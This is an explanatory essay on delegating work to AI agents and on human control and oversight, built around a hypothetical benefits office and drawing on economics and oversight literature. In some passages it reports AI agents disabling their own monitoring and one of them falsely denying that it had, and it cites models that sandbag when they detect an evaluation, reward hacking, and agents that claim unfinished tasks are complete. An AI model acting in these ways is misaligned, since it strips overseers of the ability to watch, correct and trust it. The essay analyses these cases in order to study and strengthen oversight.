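In economists' theory of delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent, which can be any person or firm acting for her. The agent has his own interests and usually knows more than she does about the work, his own abilities, or how hard he is trying.

The principal can't protect herself by writing complete instructions, because she can't foresee every situation, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes time that delegation was supposed to save. Some instructions are also useless because nobody could tell afterwards whether the agent had followed them. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. For AI, the corresponding question is who decides what the instructions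 leave open. An AI agent in the middle of a task often decides by itself, unless someone has told it when to stop and ask.

Monitoring and incentives can solve part of this problem. Suppose the office pays an outside firm to read claims, and the firm saves €4 each time its staff skim a claim instead of reading it. If the office rereads one claim in 50 and charges the firm €250 for each skimmed one it finds, skimming costs the firm an average of €5 per claim, more than it saves. Rereading 200 claims is then enough to deter skimming across 10,000. This works only if rereading reveals the skimming, and only for what the office checks. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, so a firm that earns bonuses for speed may neglect difficult claims.

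The threat of a €250 charge doesn't deter an AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they describe a close equivalent to the economists' problem. Designers may reward a system in training for something that only roughly matches what they want, and the system may learn to exploit the difference. Rewards in training therefore have the same weakness as a firm's bonuses. Audits of a system already in use don't deter it either, but the office can use them to decide what to correct or whether to replace the system.

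Even that depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. The experiments took place in controlled settings, but they give the office a reason to audit a random sample of real claims rather than test claims.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

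In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents read too much into their instructions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent silenced alerts to the company's security team while working on a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to do so. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

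OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, roughly excessive determination to finish the job. It also says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet, and it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. If the benign explanation is right, the agents had incomplete instructions and misjudged how far their permission went, but there was no conflict of interest. The false denial fits this explanation less well, although AI systems also misreport their own work by mistake. Two incidents, described by the company whose agents caused them, are too little evidence to determine whether the benign explanation is right.

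The false denial damaged the delegation more than a gap in the instructions would have, because a principal who can't watch the work relies on the agent's report. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable. That is a better remedy than telling agents to leave monitors alone, which would give them one more instruction to interpret. *Overlaying Governance* supports this approach on the general ground that it is easier to limit which resources an agent can reach than to constrain everything it might do.

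### Comprehension, instruction and control

People who find that an agent has misread an instruction need some other way to deal with it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation throughout, and they consider three human capacities essential to it:

- Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
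- Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
- Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving the system, especially when people can't understand or instruct it in the normal way.

The last definition is circular, but its examples (shutting a system down, repairing it or dismantling it) make the meaning clear. Critch and Krueger use "control" for a last resort, which is much narrower than being able to set a goal and reliably achieve it. They define all three as human capacities, partly so that their argument doesn't depend on AI systems having a point of view, and partly to keep attention on the people responsible for those systems.

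Any of the three can exist without the others. If a supplier explains exactly how its system weighs evidence but doesn't let customers change it, the managers understand the system but can't instruct it. Most people who use a chatbot can give it instructions without understanding much about how it works. A caretaker who knows nothing about benefits or software can still stop the system by cutting the power to the server.

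Critch and Krueger consider the objection that pulling the plug is just another instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics. They reply that it is still a special case because its purpose is to override the other instructions. The October cases suggest that an agent that misreads an instruction about messages might also misread an instruction to stop, whereas a power cut leaves it nothing to interpret. But people can't use a power cut to make the system do something better, so an office with only this kind of control could end wrong refusals only by ending the payments too.

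### The control paradox

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci observes in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that people often introduce new technologies to improve their control over a task, but then fear that the same technologies are taking control away. In an earlier essay, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio argued that people needn't fear robots merely because they don't steer them directly and consciously. They thought the difficult part was working out how much people can sustainably delegate to robots.

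Di Nucci's paradox concerns the fear that people who delegate to gain control will end up losing it. Whether they actually lose it depends on what they wanted to control. A householder with a thermostat gives up control of the boiler valve and gains steadier control of the temperature, which is not paradoxical if the temperature is what they wanted to control.

The benefits office is a harder case. Suppose its caseworkers decide 94% of claims correctly and an AI system would decide 98% correctly. Moving from arrangement A to arrangement E would then reduce wrong decisions from 600 a month to 200. Managers who want correct decisions would gain control, even though nobody in the office would decide claims any more.

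Then parliament changes the income rules in a way that affects 1,000 claims a month. Caseworkers could have learned the new rules in a week, but the supplier needs three months to change the system. During that time, the system gets all 3,000 affected claims wrong. At 400 fewer mistakes a month, it needs seven and a half months of normal operation to make up for them.

During those three months the managers have lost the power to choose the income rules, but the AI system hasn't gained it, since it can't choose them either. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control because AI disrupts what they do, without any AI gaining control.

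Delegation to AI can thus increase or reduce control, depending largely on whether the delegator can still change the goal and take the task back. The ability to take the task back tends to weaken with time. In the first month, the office could return to arrangement A within a week. After five years of good results, most of the caseworkers will have left, and the managers' right to cancel the contract will be of little use if nobody else can decide 10,000 claims a month. Good performance makes this more likely, because it removes the obvious reason for keeping the caseworkers. The fear Di Nucci describes seems justified here.

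### Agents that delegate to other agents

The agent that collects documents may pass on parts of its task, perhaps giving foreign papers to a translation agent and tax records to a search agent. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to delegate to one another far more in the future. Agents may also delegate to people, much as ride-hailing software already assigns trips to drivers.

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, in that order. In these terms, the office has gone from single/single to single/multi delegation. If a second office starts using the same translation agent, the delegation becomes multi/multi, and the two offices may want different things from the agent. Critch and Krueger expect both numbers to grow around any powerful system, because outsiders will want a share in controlling it and its makers will want to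 sell copies.

A long-standing rule in computer security is that nobody can pass on more permission than they have. An agent that may read the tax records of 300 claimants can let a helper agent read some of those records, but not anyone else's. *Overlaying Governance* describes other limits. A delegator can make a permission depend on a date or on another condition, such as the region. A delegator can also require several people to authorize the permission, or cap the number of times agents may pass it on. The cap matters because the number of agents can grow quickly. If every agent can pass work to five others, three rounds of onward delegation bring in 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. With a cap of one round, there would be only five.

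Permissions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read a claimant's medical file and write to her landlord, but if it writes to the landlord just after reading the file, it could reveal her illness. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys attempts to deal with problems like this, including Bounded Agents, a scheme that records an agent's actions so that it can reject prohibited combinations.

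These limits do not prevent a task's meaning from changing as it is handed over. If each hand-over preserves the office's meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 81% of tasks will keep their meaning through four hand-overs. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. This zone is wide for current AI systems, because they generally comply unless a request breaks a firm rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a person, but agents that ask too often would make the supervisor an operator again.

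Withdrawing permission from a whole chain is harder than granting it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA, which represents delegations as a network and lets a delegator cut a single link. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as one independent route of authorization remains valid. Suppose the office's document agent and its appeals agent both use the translation agent. If the office cuts the link from the document agent, the translation agent can still read files for appeals. That is fine if the office is only reorganizing the work, but if it has discovered that the translation agent leaks personal data, it has to find and cut both links.

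*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) is about withdrawing permissions from agents that run asynchronously. Such an agent may still be acting on a permission after the office has cancelled it. Expiry times help because they work even if a cancellation never arrives. If every permission lapses after an hour unless the office renews it, and no agent can grant one that outlasts its own, the whole chain loses access within an hour of the office stopping renewals, though this does not undo letters the agents have already sent.

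### Completing a task and governing a society

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems.

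Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

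According to Mills, supporters of handing over some decisions draw a comparison with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if an AI system could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Critics see a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

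Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the issue to autocracy, which greater efficiency would not justify either. He thought the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks that giving AI more freedom in this work is often desirable and will save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without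 doing anything different in their products.

Axios stood by its reporting after the reply, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer Amodei's support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

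Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. It works less well for public administration, because much of governing consists of tasks. An AI system that decided 10,000 benefit claims from beginning to end would determine who gets public money. If parliament has settled the rules, including how much worse it is to refuse an eligible person than to pay an ineligible one, the system is completing a task. Otherwise, it is also doing a little of the governing.

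Delegated tasks can also accumulate. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though no machine will have formally replaced a government. A parliament could still vote to take any task back, but like an office whose caseworkers have all left, it would have nobody who knew how to do the work. Amodei, Wang and Altman would all keep humans in charge of government. None of their statements specifies how many tasks a society can delegate before it loses the practical ability to take them back.

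## Approval, veto and later review

A supervisor can change one decision without taking back the whole task. Depending on how the office organises the work, she may be able to withhold her approval, veto the decision before it takes effect, correct the system afterwards or write a better rule for future decisions. People use "human in the loop" for several of these, and for much else. Computer scientists apply it both to a worker who labels examples for a system in training and to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to clarify the vocabulary by asking what would happen if the person did nothing.

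### Gates and switches

According to Baum and Laux, a person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can't produce a decision without her. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions without her but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. In arrangement B, where a caseworker must approve each recommendation, a claim she never opens stays undecided, so she is a gate. In arrangement C, the AI system's decision takes effect after 24 hours unless she vetoes it, so she is a switch.

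Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between approval at step 5 of the 1978 scale and veto at step 6. On the scale, the move looks like one more small increase in the machine's authority. They want to keep the scale but mark this change.

Staff shortages show the difference between B and C. Suppose an office needs ten caseworkers to check its 460 daily claims, at 46 claims each. If five of them are off with flu for a working week, 1,150 claims go unchecked under either arrangement. In B, those 1,150 people are still waiting for a decision on Friday, while in C their decisions have taken effect, or soon will, unchecked. Managers are likely to notice the queue first, and the caseworkers in B may then clear it by approving claims they haven't read, which leaves the office with the same problem as in C.

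Taken literally, the first definition fits nobody in B, because a colleague can approve a claim when the usual caseworker is ill. It works only if "a person" means whoever holds the role. Many offices would also mix the two arrangements. Suppose the AI system decides 9,000 simple claims by itself and refers 1,000 doubtful ones to caseworkers. The caseworkers are then neither in the loop nor on the loop of the process as a whole, because it can produce some of its decisions without them but not all.

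The solution is to divide the process into separate decisions and classify each one. Baum and Laux do this for a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, sets its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She has no role during emergency braking, though she may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Likewise, the caseworkers are in the loop for the 1,000 doubtful claims and may have no role in the other 9,000. An office that advertises "a human in the loop" should therefore specify which decisions this covers.

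It should also specify what happens if nobody decides before the deadline. If claims in B lapsed after 30 days without approval, a caseworker would still have to approve every payment, but a claim could be refused without anyone deciding to refuse it. The approval requirement would then protect the office against wrong payments but not claimants against wrong refusals.

### Signing off and staying silent

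A caseworker may read a decision and agree with it. In B she has to sign it, and her signature puts it into effect, even if signing is routine. In C she does nothing, and the outcome is the same as if she hadn't read it. Baum and Laux still see some value in her silence, because she would have stopped the decision if it had been wrong, which isn't true of a decision that nobody read.

The office's records won't distinguish a decision that staff examined and let stand from one they never examined, since neither has a veto against it. To find out how many decisions its staff examined, the office has to record when they look at a decision as well as when they veto one. If it also holds every decision back until someone has clicked "seen", it has turned C into B.

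When a caseworker in C uses her veto, she becomes as necessary to that outcome as an approver would be. If caseworkers veto 2% of the month's 10,000 decisions, 200 outcomes depend on a caseworker's act, compared with all 10,000 in B. Neither figure measures how much thought anyone gave to a claim. Baum and Laux accept that someone who approves everything unread is in the loop, so they define an overseer separately, as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They leave open how much reduction is substantial, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

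### Live, afterwards and in advance

People on the loop can supervise an AI system live, after the fact or in advance. Live supervision allows someone to intervene before a decision takes effect. Supervision after the fact changes how the system behaves in future, as the weekly reviews in arrangement D do. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study from 2026, classifies its own setting as supervision after the fact because people there reviewed the AI system periodically. Supervision in advance sets the limits within which the system decides, as the managers do in arrangement E.

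Supervision is live if people can check a decision before it takes effect, even if they do so days after it is made. If the AI system decided claims on Monday and the office checked the decisions before releasing them on Friday, the check would still be live. Supervision is therefore live in A, B and C, where a caseworker could have prevented the refusal of the woman with a good claim, but not in D and E, where the staff and managers could not have prevented it.

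The staff in D might still reopen her case and pay her what she is owed. That would change her outcome as well as the system's future behaviour, so it doesn't fit the second group well. The reopening would count as live if the decision process ended only when the time for appeals ran out, but the label would then depend on a deadline that somebody chose, and the woman would still have spent a week without money.

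Baum and Laux give three features that distinguish setting limits in advance from ordinary design: the system is already in service, the limits are meant for one particular use of it, and people can inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's lifetime is design. Limits can be set in advance on a system already in service because the supplier's service and the office's use start at different times. When the office writes its rules for next month, its own use has not begun, but the supplier's system may have been running for years.

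### Rules that someone revisits

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents make supervision in advance unavoidable. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply, the agent would save her little time. If she only looked at overall patterns occasionally, she would see too little of what she cares about. One week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Most of them are with her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal looked like neglect of her students, which she would never have agreed to.

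Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" that lists the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a case back to her. The agent works within the agenda, and she revises it after reading the record of what the agent did. After the week of refusals, she might add that students come before journalists, and that the agent must ask her before turning the same student away twice. Rules like the second one bring back live supervision for the kinds of cases she chose in advance.

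In this example, the new rule fixed the fault, but only after a review of the week's work had exposed it. This is consistent with Baum and colleagues' view that inspection drives the whole cycle. Rules set in advance therefore give people little control over an open-ended task if nobody reads the results.

The cycle can fail in four places, and Baum and colleagues assign responsibility for each failure. The leader is responsible if she wrote a poor agenda or neglected to read the records, though a supplier that provides unreadable records shares the blame for poor inspection. The supplier is responsible if the system couldn't take in the agenda, or took it in and didn't follow it. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and review meetings can produce good paperwork without affecting the agent.

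They also conclude that if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and current technology can't support it, people should postpone using the agent instead of relaxing the standard. That could rule out many agents at present. They cite a live test of deployed agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. An inspector who relied on the agent's report would miss that failure.

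### One person in two roles

An office may ask the same caseworker to approve an AI system's recommendations and to oversee the system. Baum and Laux think this is possible, but they insist that the two roles are distinct. An approver is part of the process that an overseer is supposed to watch from outside. A driver has both roles if her self-driving car needs her approval to change its destination but steers by itself while she watches.

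Approving an AI system's recommendations, however carefully, is not in itself oversight. The distinction matters because someone should also check the approvals. Suppose 4% of the recommendations are wrong and the approver notices half of those. She will disagree with 2% of recommendations and, if her managers ask how reliable the system is, will honestly report a 2% error rate. If she paid less attention, she would notice fewer errors and report a lower rate, which would make the system look more reliable.

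Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. The first is to add layers of oversight, so that one person deals with individual decisions while others study patterns across many decisions or check that the office follows the law. The second is to build in comparisons that reveal disagreement. For instance, a colleague could decide 500 of the same claims without seeing the recommendations. If she decided them all correctly, she would disagree with the system about 20 times, twice as often as the approver did. The second remedy strengthens the first, because a team that studies only the approver's records will miss whatever the approver missed.

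Complete separation also has a drawback, because an overseer who never decides a claim may become less familiar with the work. Someone who works on claims every day knows what an odd one looks like, and Baum and Laux concede that taking part keeps people engaged and familiar with the work.

### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for practical measures before or during operation and "oversight" for later review and governance. In their account, control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to find them, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. They call the two together supervision. The division comes partly from management research. In 2017 Cullen and Brennan found that people writing about company boards used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan took control to include the power to start,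 limit or end an action, and oversight to mean watching what others do.

Timing alone doesn't separate oversight from control. Companies often hire people to attack an AI system before its release, a practice known as red-teaming. Manheim and Homewood classify this as oversight, even though it happens before the system is in use, because finding a weakness doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to add a safeguard, which is control. The caseworker in C does both within a few minutes, overseeing the system while she reads its decisions and controlling it when she vetoes one.

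Oversight in this sense includes repairs, such as a bank reversing a fraudulent transfer. The staff in D who reopen a wrong refusal therefore fit naturally here, though not under the three timings. Oversight also includes accident reports, which come too late for the people harmed but warn other firms.

Control in advance requires that someone has defined the limits for every relevant situation, or that a person stands by to judge the rest. Engineers can meet this condition for a car's fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. It is much harder to meet for a system whose surroundings or uses change. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger being able to take over in heavy rain. If parents use the car to send their children to school, the children can't take over, so the plan fails even though nobody has changed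 the software.

To describe who acts at which level, they borrow a grid that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum drew up for autonomous weapons. Its columns are the periods before, during and after use. Its three rows are perspectives on control, which *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* explains as follows:

- The engineering row concerns the feedback loop that compares a system's output with its goal.
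- The socio-technical row concerns which person or system can influence the behaviour of another.
- The governance row concerns which institutions supervise the people and systems involved.

In the benefits office, engineers who set the refusal cut-off before launch belong in the first row, a caseworker with a veto in the second, and a parliamentary inquiry into last year's refusals in the third. Manheim and Homewood use "control" only for the first two rows, because they count all governance as oversight.

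When the grid appeared in 2021, its cell for governance during use was empty. Institutions approved weapons beforehand and investigated afterwards, but none oversaw the people in charge while a weapon was operating. Tsamados and colleagues think continuous auditing of AI systems could now fill this gap. For the office, that might mean an ombudsman who can see decisions as they go out, without waiting for complaints.

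### Where the process ends

In Manheim and Homewood's production line example, whether the inspector's work counts as oversight or control also depends on where a manager draws the boundary of the process. Her rejections are oversight that makes up for the machine's failures if she is considered outside the process, but control if she and the machine are considered one system. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but want it stated openly, along with the purpose of the inspection.

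The choice affects the figures that managers see. Suppose the machine makes 50 defective items in every 1,000 and the inspector catches 45 of them. The machine's defect rate is 5%, but only about 0.5% of the items that leave the factory are defective. A manager who knows only the second figure, which is the one customers care about, may conclude that the machine is excellent and that the inspector, who rejects few items, is an unnecessary expense.

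The question of what counts as control and what counts as later repair also arises inside AI systems. A language model may consider an unacceptable answer while reasoning and then drop it. Manheim and Homewood treat the whole reasoning model as the relevant system, so they count this filtering as control. If a user then retrains the model to remove its safeguards, the control existed but has failed. Courts also have to draw boundaries. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

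Baum and Laux's definitions also depend on the boundary, but they leave less room for choice because they turn on what happens if the human does nothing. Once the manager has decided that the process ends when a box leaves the factory, she can ask whether a box would leave if the inspector did nothing. The inspector is in the loop if every box needs her stamp, and on the loop if boxes leave unless she pulls them off the belt. The factory example doesn't specify which arrangement applies.

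### A form for documenting supervision

Manheim and Homewood offer a seven-entry form on which an organisation can record each measure it relies on. For arrangement C, the form might read as follows.

| Entry | Arrangement C |
|---|---|
| Name of the measure | Veto within 24 hours |
| Time and type | During operation; human control |
| Risks it addresses | Wrong refusals and wrong payments |
| Human involvement | Caseworkers read decisions and may veto them |
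| Conditions it needs | Ten caseworkers on duty, with access to the full files |
| Ways it can fail | Staff overlook errors, or are too few to read every decision |
| Plan for reviewing it | Every three months, a second team decides 500 of the claims afresh |

The form is useful because whoever completes it must name the risk and state how the measure could fail. Many descriptions of supervision stop at the fourth entry. Manheim and Homewood want the organisation to publish the completed form, with an argument that the measures are sufficient, or have outsiders review both. Otherwise, they warn, nobody can distinguish the organisation's claims from a show of safety.

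For organisations with no better measure, they suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the five healthy caseworkers in C look at half of the wrong decisions, notice 60% of those they look at and veto 90% of those in time. They stop 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of the wrong decisions. All ten caseworkers would stop 54%, so the flu has halved the protection claimants get. Coverage here has to mean the share of wrong decisions that staff look at, which nobody knows directly. It will be higher than the share of all decisions they look at if they are good at choosing which ones to read.

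### Supervision or teamwork

Both accounts describe a process that runs and a person who approves, corrects or limits it. Tsamados and colleagues prefer to see control as something that people and AI systems produce together. They call intervention when something goes wrong "negative control", and contrast it with "positive control", in which a person contributes to the system's behaviour throughout. Their model for positive control is human–machine teaming, in which the person and the machine pass tasks back and forth as the situation changes.

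On their account, teaming has four requirements. The members need a shared understanding of the task and of one another's abilities. They must tell each other when something changes, such as a fault or a loss of confidence. They must be able to commit to a course of action so that others can rely on it. Over time, they also need to develop conventions that make their behaviour more predictable. A caseworker and an AI system might handle a difficult claim this way. The system points out a gap in the rent payments, the caseworker remembers that the landlord went bankrupt that spring, and the system searches for the court notice.

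Evidence that teaming improves control is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies by O'Neill and colleagues, which found that most of the research used laboratory simulations and games. They add that research on teaming has mainly aimed to improve performance and has paid little attention to control. They wrote in 2024 that a shared understanding was arguably the hardest requirement to meet with foundation models, partly because the models lacked reasoning and planning. That obstacle has since shrunk, as the agents that Baum and colleagues describe plan long tasks and divide them into parts. Better planning may make an agent a better teammate, but users have fewer chances to work with an agent that runs alone for hours.

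Shared understanding can also weaken a supervisor's judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their own view before comparing it with the machine's and people who think through the machine. In one of their examples, an intensive care doctor oversees an early-warning system. After long use, she has learned to judge danger in the system's terms, and she does so even when she overrides it. She may have become a better doctor, but she is less able to notice dangers the system was not built to detect.

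Tsamados and colleagues ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. This test is too generous, because a caseworker who reads only the AI system's summary of each file would pass it. She could open the file and judge for herself, but that offers no protection if she doesn't do it. Tsamados and colleagues could reply that teammates need to share an understanding of their roles and limits but don't need to agree on each case. A caseworker who knows that the system reads foreign documents badly is better placed to disagree with it. Teaming also doesn't settle what happens if the caseworker does nothing. However she and the system arrived at a view of the rent, the payment could either wait for her approval or go ahead without it.

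### The two accounts compared

Neither pair discusses a benefits office, so the table applies their definitions to the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| A: a caseworker decides each claim | In the loop | Control during operation, if software assists her |
| B: a caseworker must approve | In the loop | Control during operation |
| C: a caseworker may veto within 24 hours | On the loop, live | Oversight when she reads, control when she vetoes |
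| D: staff review decisions weekly | On the loop, after the fact | Oversight; any new settings are control from then on |
| E: managers set rules in advance | On the loop, in advance, if they can revise the rules | The enforced rules are control; setting policy is oversight |

The two accounts mostly address different questions about A to D and can both be right, but they conflict over E. Under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, rules that software enforces before anything goes wrong clearly count as control, and E has more control than D, where staff act only after claimants have suffered. For Baum and Laux, the managers in E are at most on the loop, and they aren't overseers because they don't watch the system in use. The staff in D may be overseers. E might therefore more easily satisfy a law that required "human control", and D one that required "human oversight".

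An auditor would also check different things under each view. Suppose the managers' rule is to refuse anyone without valid proof of identity, and the AI system can't read certain foreign birth certificates. An auditor who treats the rule as control checks that it covers every relevant situation and that the software applies it correctly. She will find the fault only if she thinks to test foreign certificates. An auditor who follows Baum and colleagues asks whether anyone reviews the pattern of refusals and revises the rule. Nobody in E does, so she fails the office without needing to know what is wrong with the system.

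The second audit is more practical for work as varied as benefit claims, because nobody can list every situation in advance. But inspection finds a fault only after it has affected somebody. An office that underpays a claimant can still pay her what it owes and change the rule. If an agent deletes the only copy of its records, nobody can recover them, so an agent with that ability needs a limit that prevents the first mistake.

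## What a supervisor must know and notice

A caseworker with a veto can stop a wrong refusal only if she notices that it is wrong. In arrangement C, she reads about 46 decisions a day and has to pick out the few that are wrong.

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. It calls a supervisor effective if and only if she meets four conditions for reliably averting a risk: something she could do would avert it (causal power), she knows what to do and when (epistemic access), she is able to do it (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

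Causal power means that the supervisor can change the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need the freedom to disregard a ranking and report faults to the supplier. She lacks causal power if she can only watch, or if her control seems to work but doesn't, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. In the benefits office, that could be a veto button that sends a message to a mailbox nobody opens.

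Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The caseworker needs to know what the claimant sent in, what the rules require and what her veto will do, but she doesn't need to know how the AI system works inside. If she sees only a one-page summary that leaves out the document the system misread, she can't recognise the mistake.

Self-control means that the supervisor can choose and carry out any of the actions open to her. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Someone can act by reflex and still count as self-controlled, as when she hits the stop button because a robot is swinging towards a colleague.

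The least technical condition is that the supervisor has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions could use his power to overturn high rankings for people of colour. A personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also keep the selection fair faces a more ordinary conflict, since the only way to correct unfairness may be to invite people who look weaker on paper. A reporting rule can also distort intentions. If a caseworker has to justify every veto in writing but never has to explain why she didn't veto a decision, she may let doubtful decisions stand.

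On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An effective supervisor is someone who is morally responsible in this sense and also has fitting intentions. An office that withholds files from a caseworker therefore can't fairly blame her for missing what was in them. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this account to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

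Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. By that definition, a caseworker who could open the files but never bothers lacks access, so she would escape responsibility through her own neglect. It seems better to say that she has access if she could find out what she needs to know with reasonable effort. Her failure then lies in her self-control or her intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest the same diagnosis for "learned carelessness", the neglect that sets in when a system has worked well for a long time.

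### From one supervisor to an organisation

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions but judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They define oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

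An auditor applying the four conditions would examine the caseworker's powers, knowledge, alertness and motives. Under the newer definition, the auditor would compare how many claimants suffer from mistakes with and without the caseworker. A well-informed, conscientious caseworker could pass the first inspection but turn out, on the second, to increase the number of claimants harmed. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the caseworker's knowledge must have been insufficient after all, but the auditor would have discovered that only by counting.

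The newer definition also allows several people to meet the conditions jointly. For example, a caseworker might notice that the system misreads foreign birth certificates, but only the supplier can retrain it. The oversight then works only if her report reaches someone at the supplier who acts on it.

Gaube and colleagues describe such arrangements in two layers. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer and step in. Gaube and colleagues usually divide the oversight layer further, much as Baum and Laux suggest, into people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns and people who enforce laws and contracts.

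Dividing the work of oversight also creates a risk that each person will leave it to someone else. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried out their framework on a hiring process in which two people had formal responsibility for oversight.

They also divide noticing into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the supervisor has to detect it, and she has to interpret it correctly. The benefits system might record a confidence score for its reading of each document but never show it to caseworkers. It might show the score in small grey type that nobody sees. Or a caseworker might see a low score and conclude that the claimant had forged the certificate, when the scan was just poor. Better screens would solve the second problem but do little for the third.

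People also expect different things of oversight. The least demanding version is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person must find wrong outputs while the system seems to be working. The most ambitious aim, synergy, is for the person and the machine to do better together than either would alone. An office that adds a caseworker to make an already accurate AI system more accurate is hoping for synergy, and may not know that people rarely achieve it.

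### Watching a machine that is usually right

Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the difficulty of supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to make sure it does so properly. She can't check every step because the computer takes in more information and acts on it faster than she can. At best, she can judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

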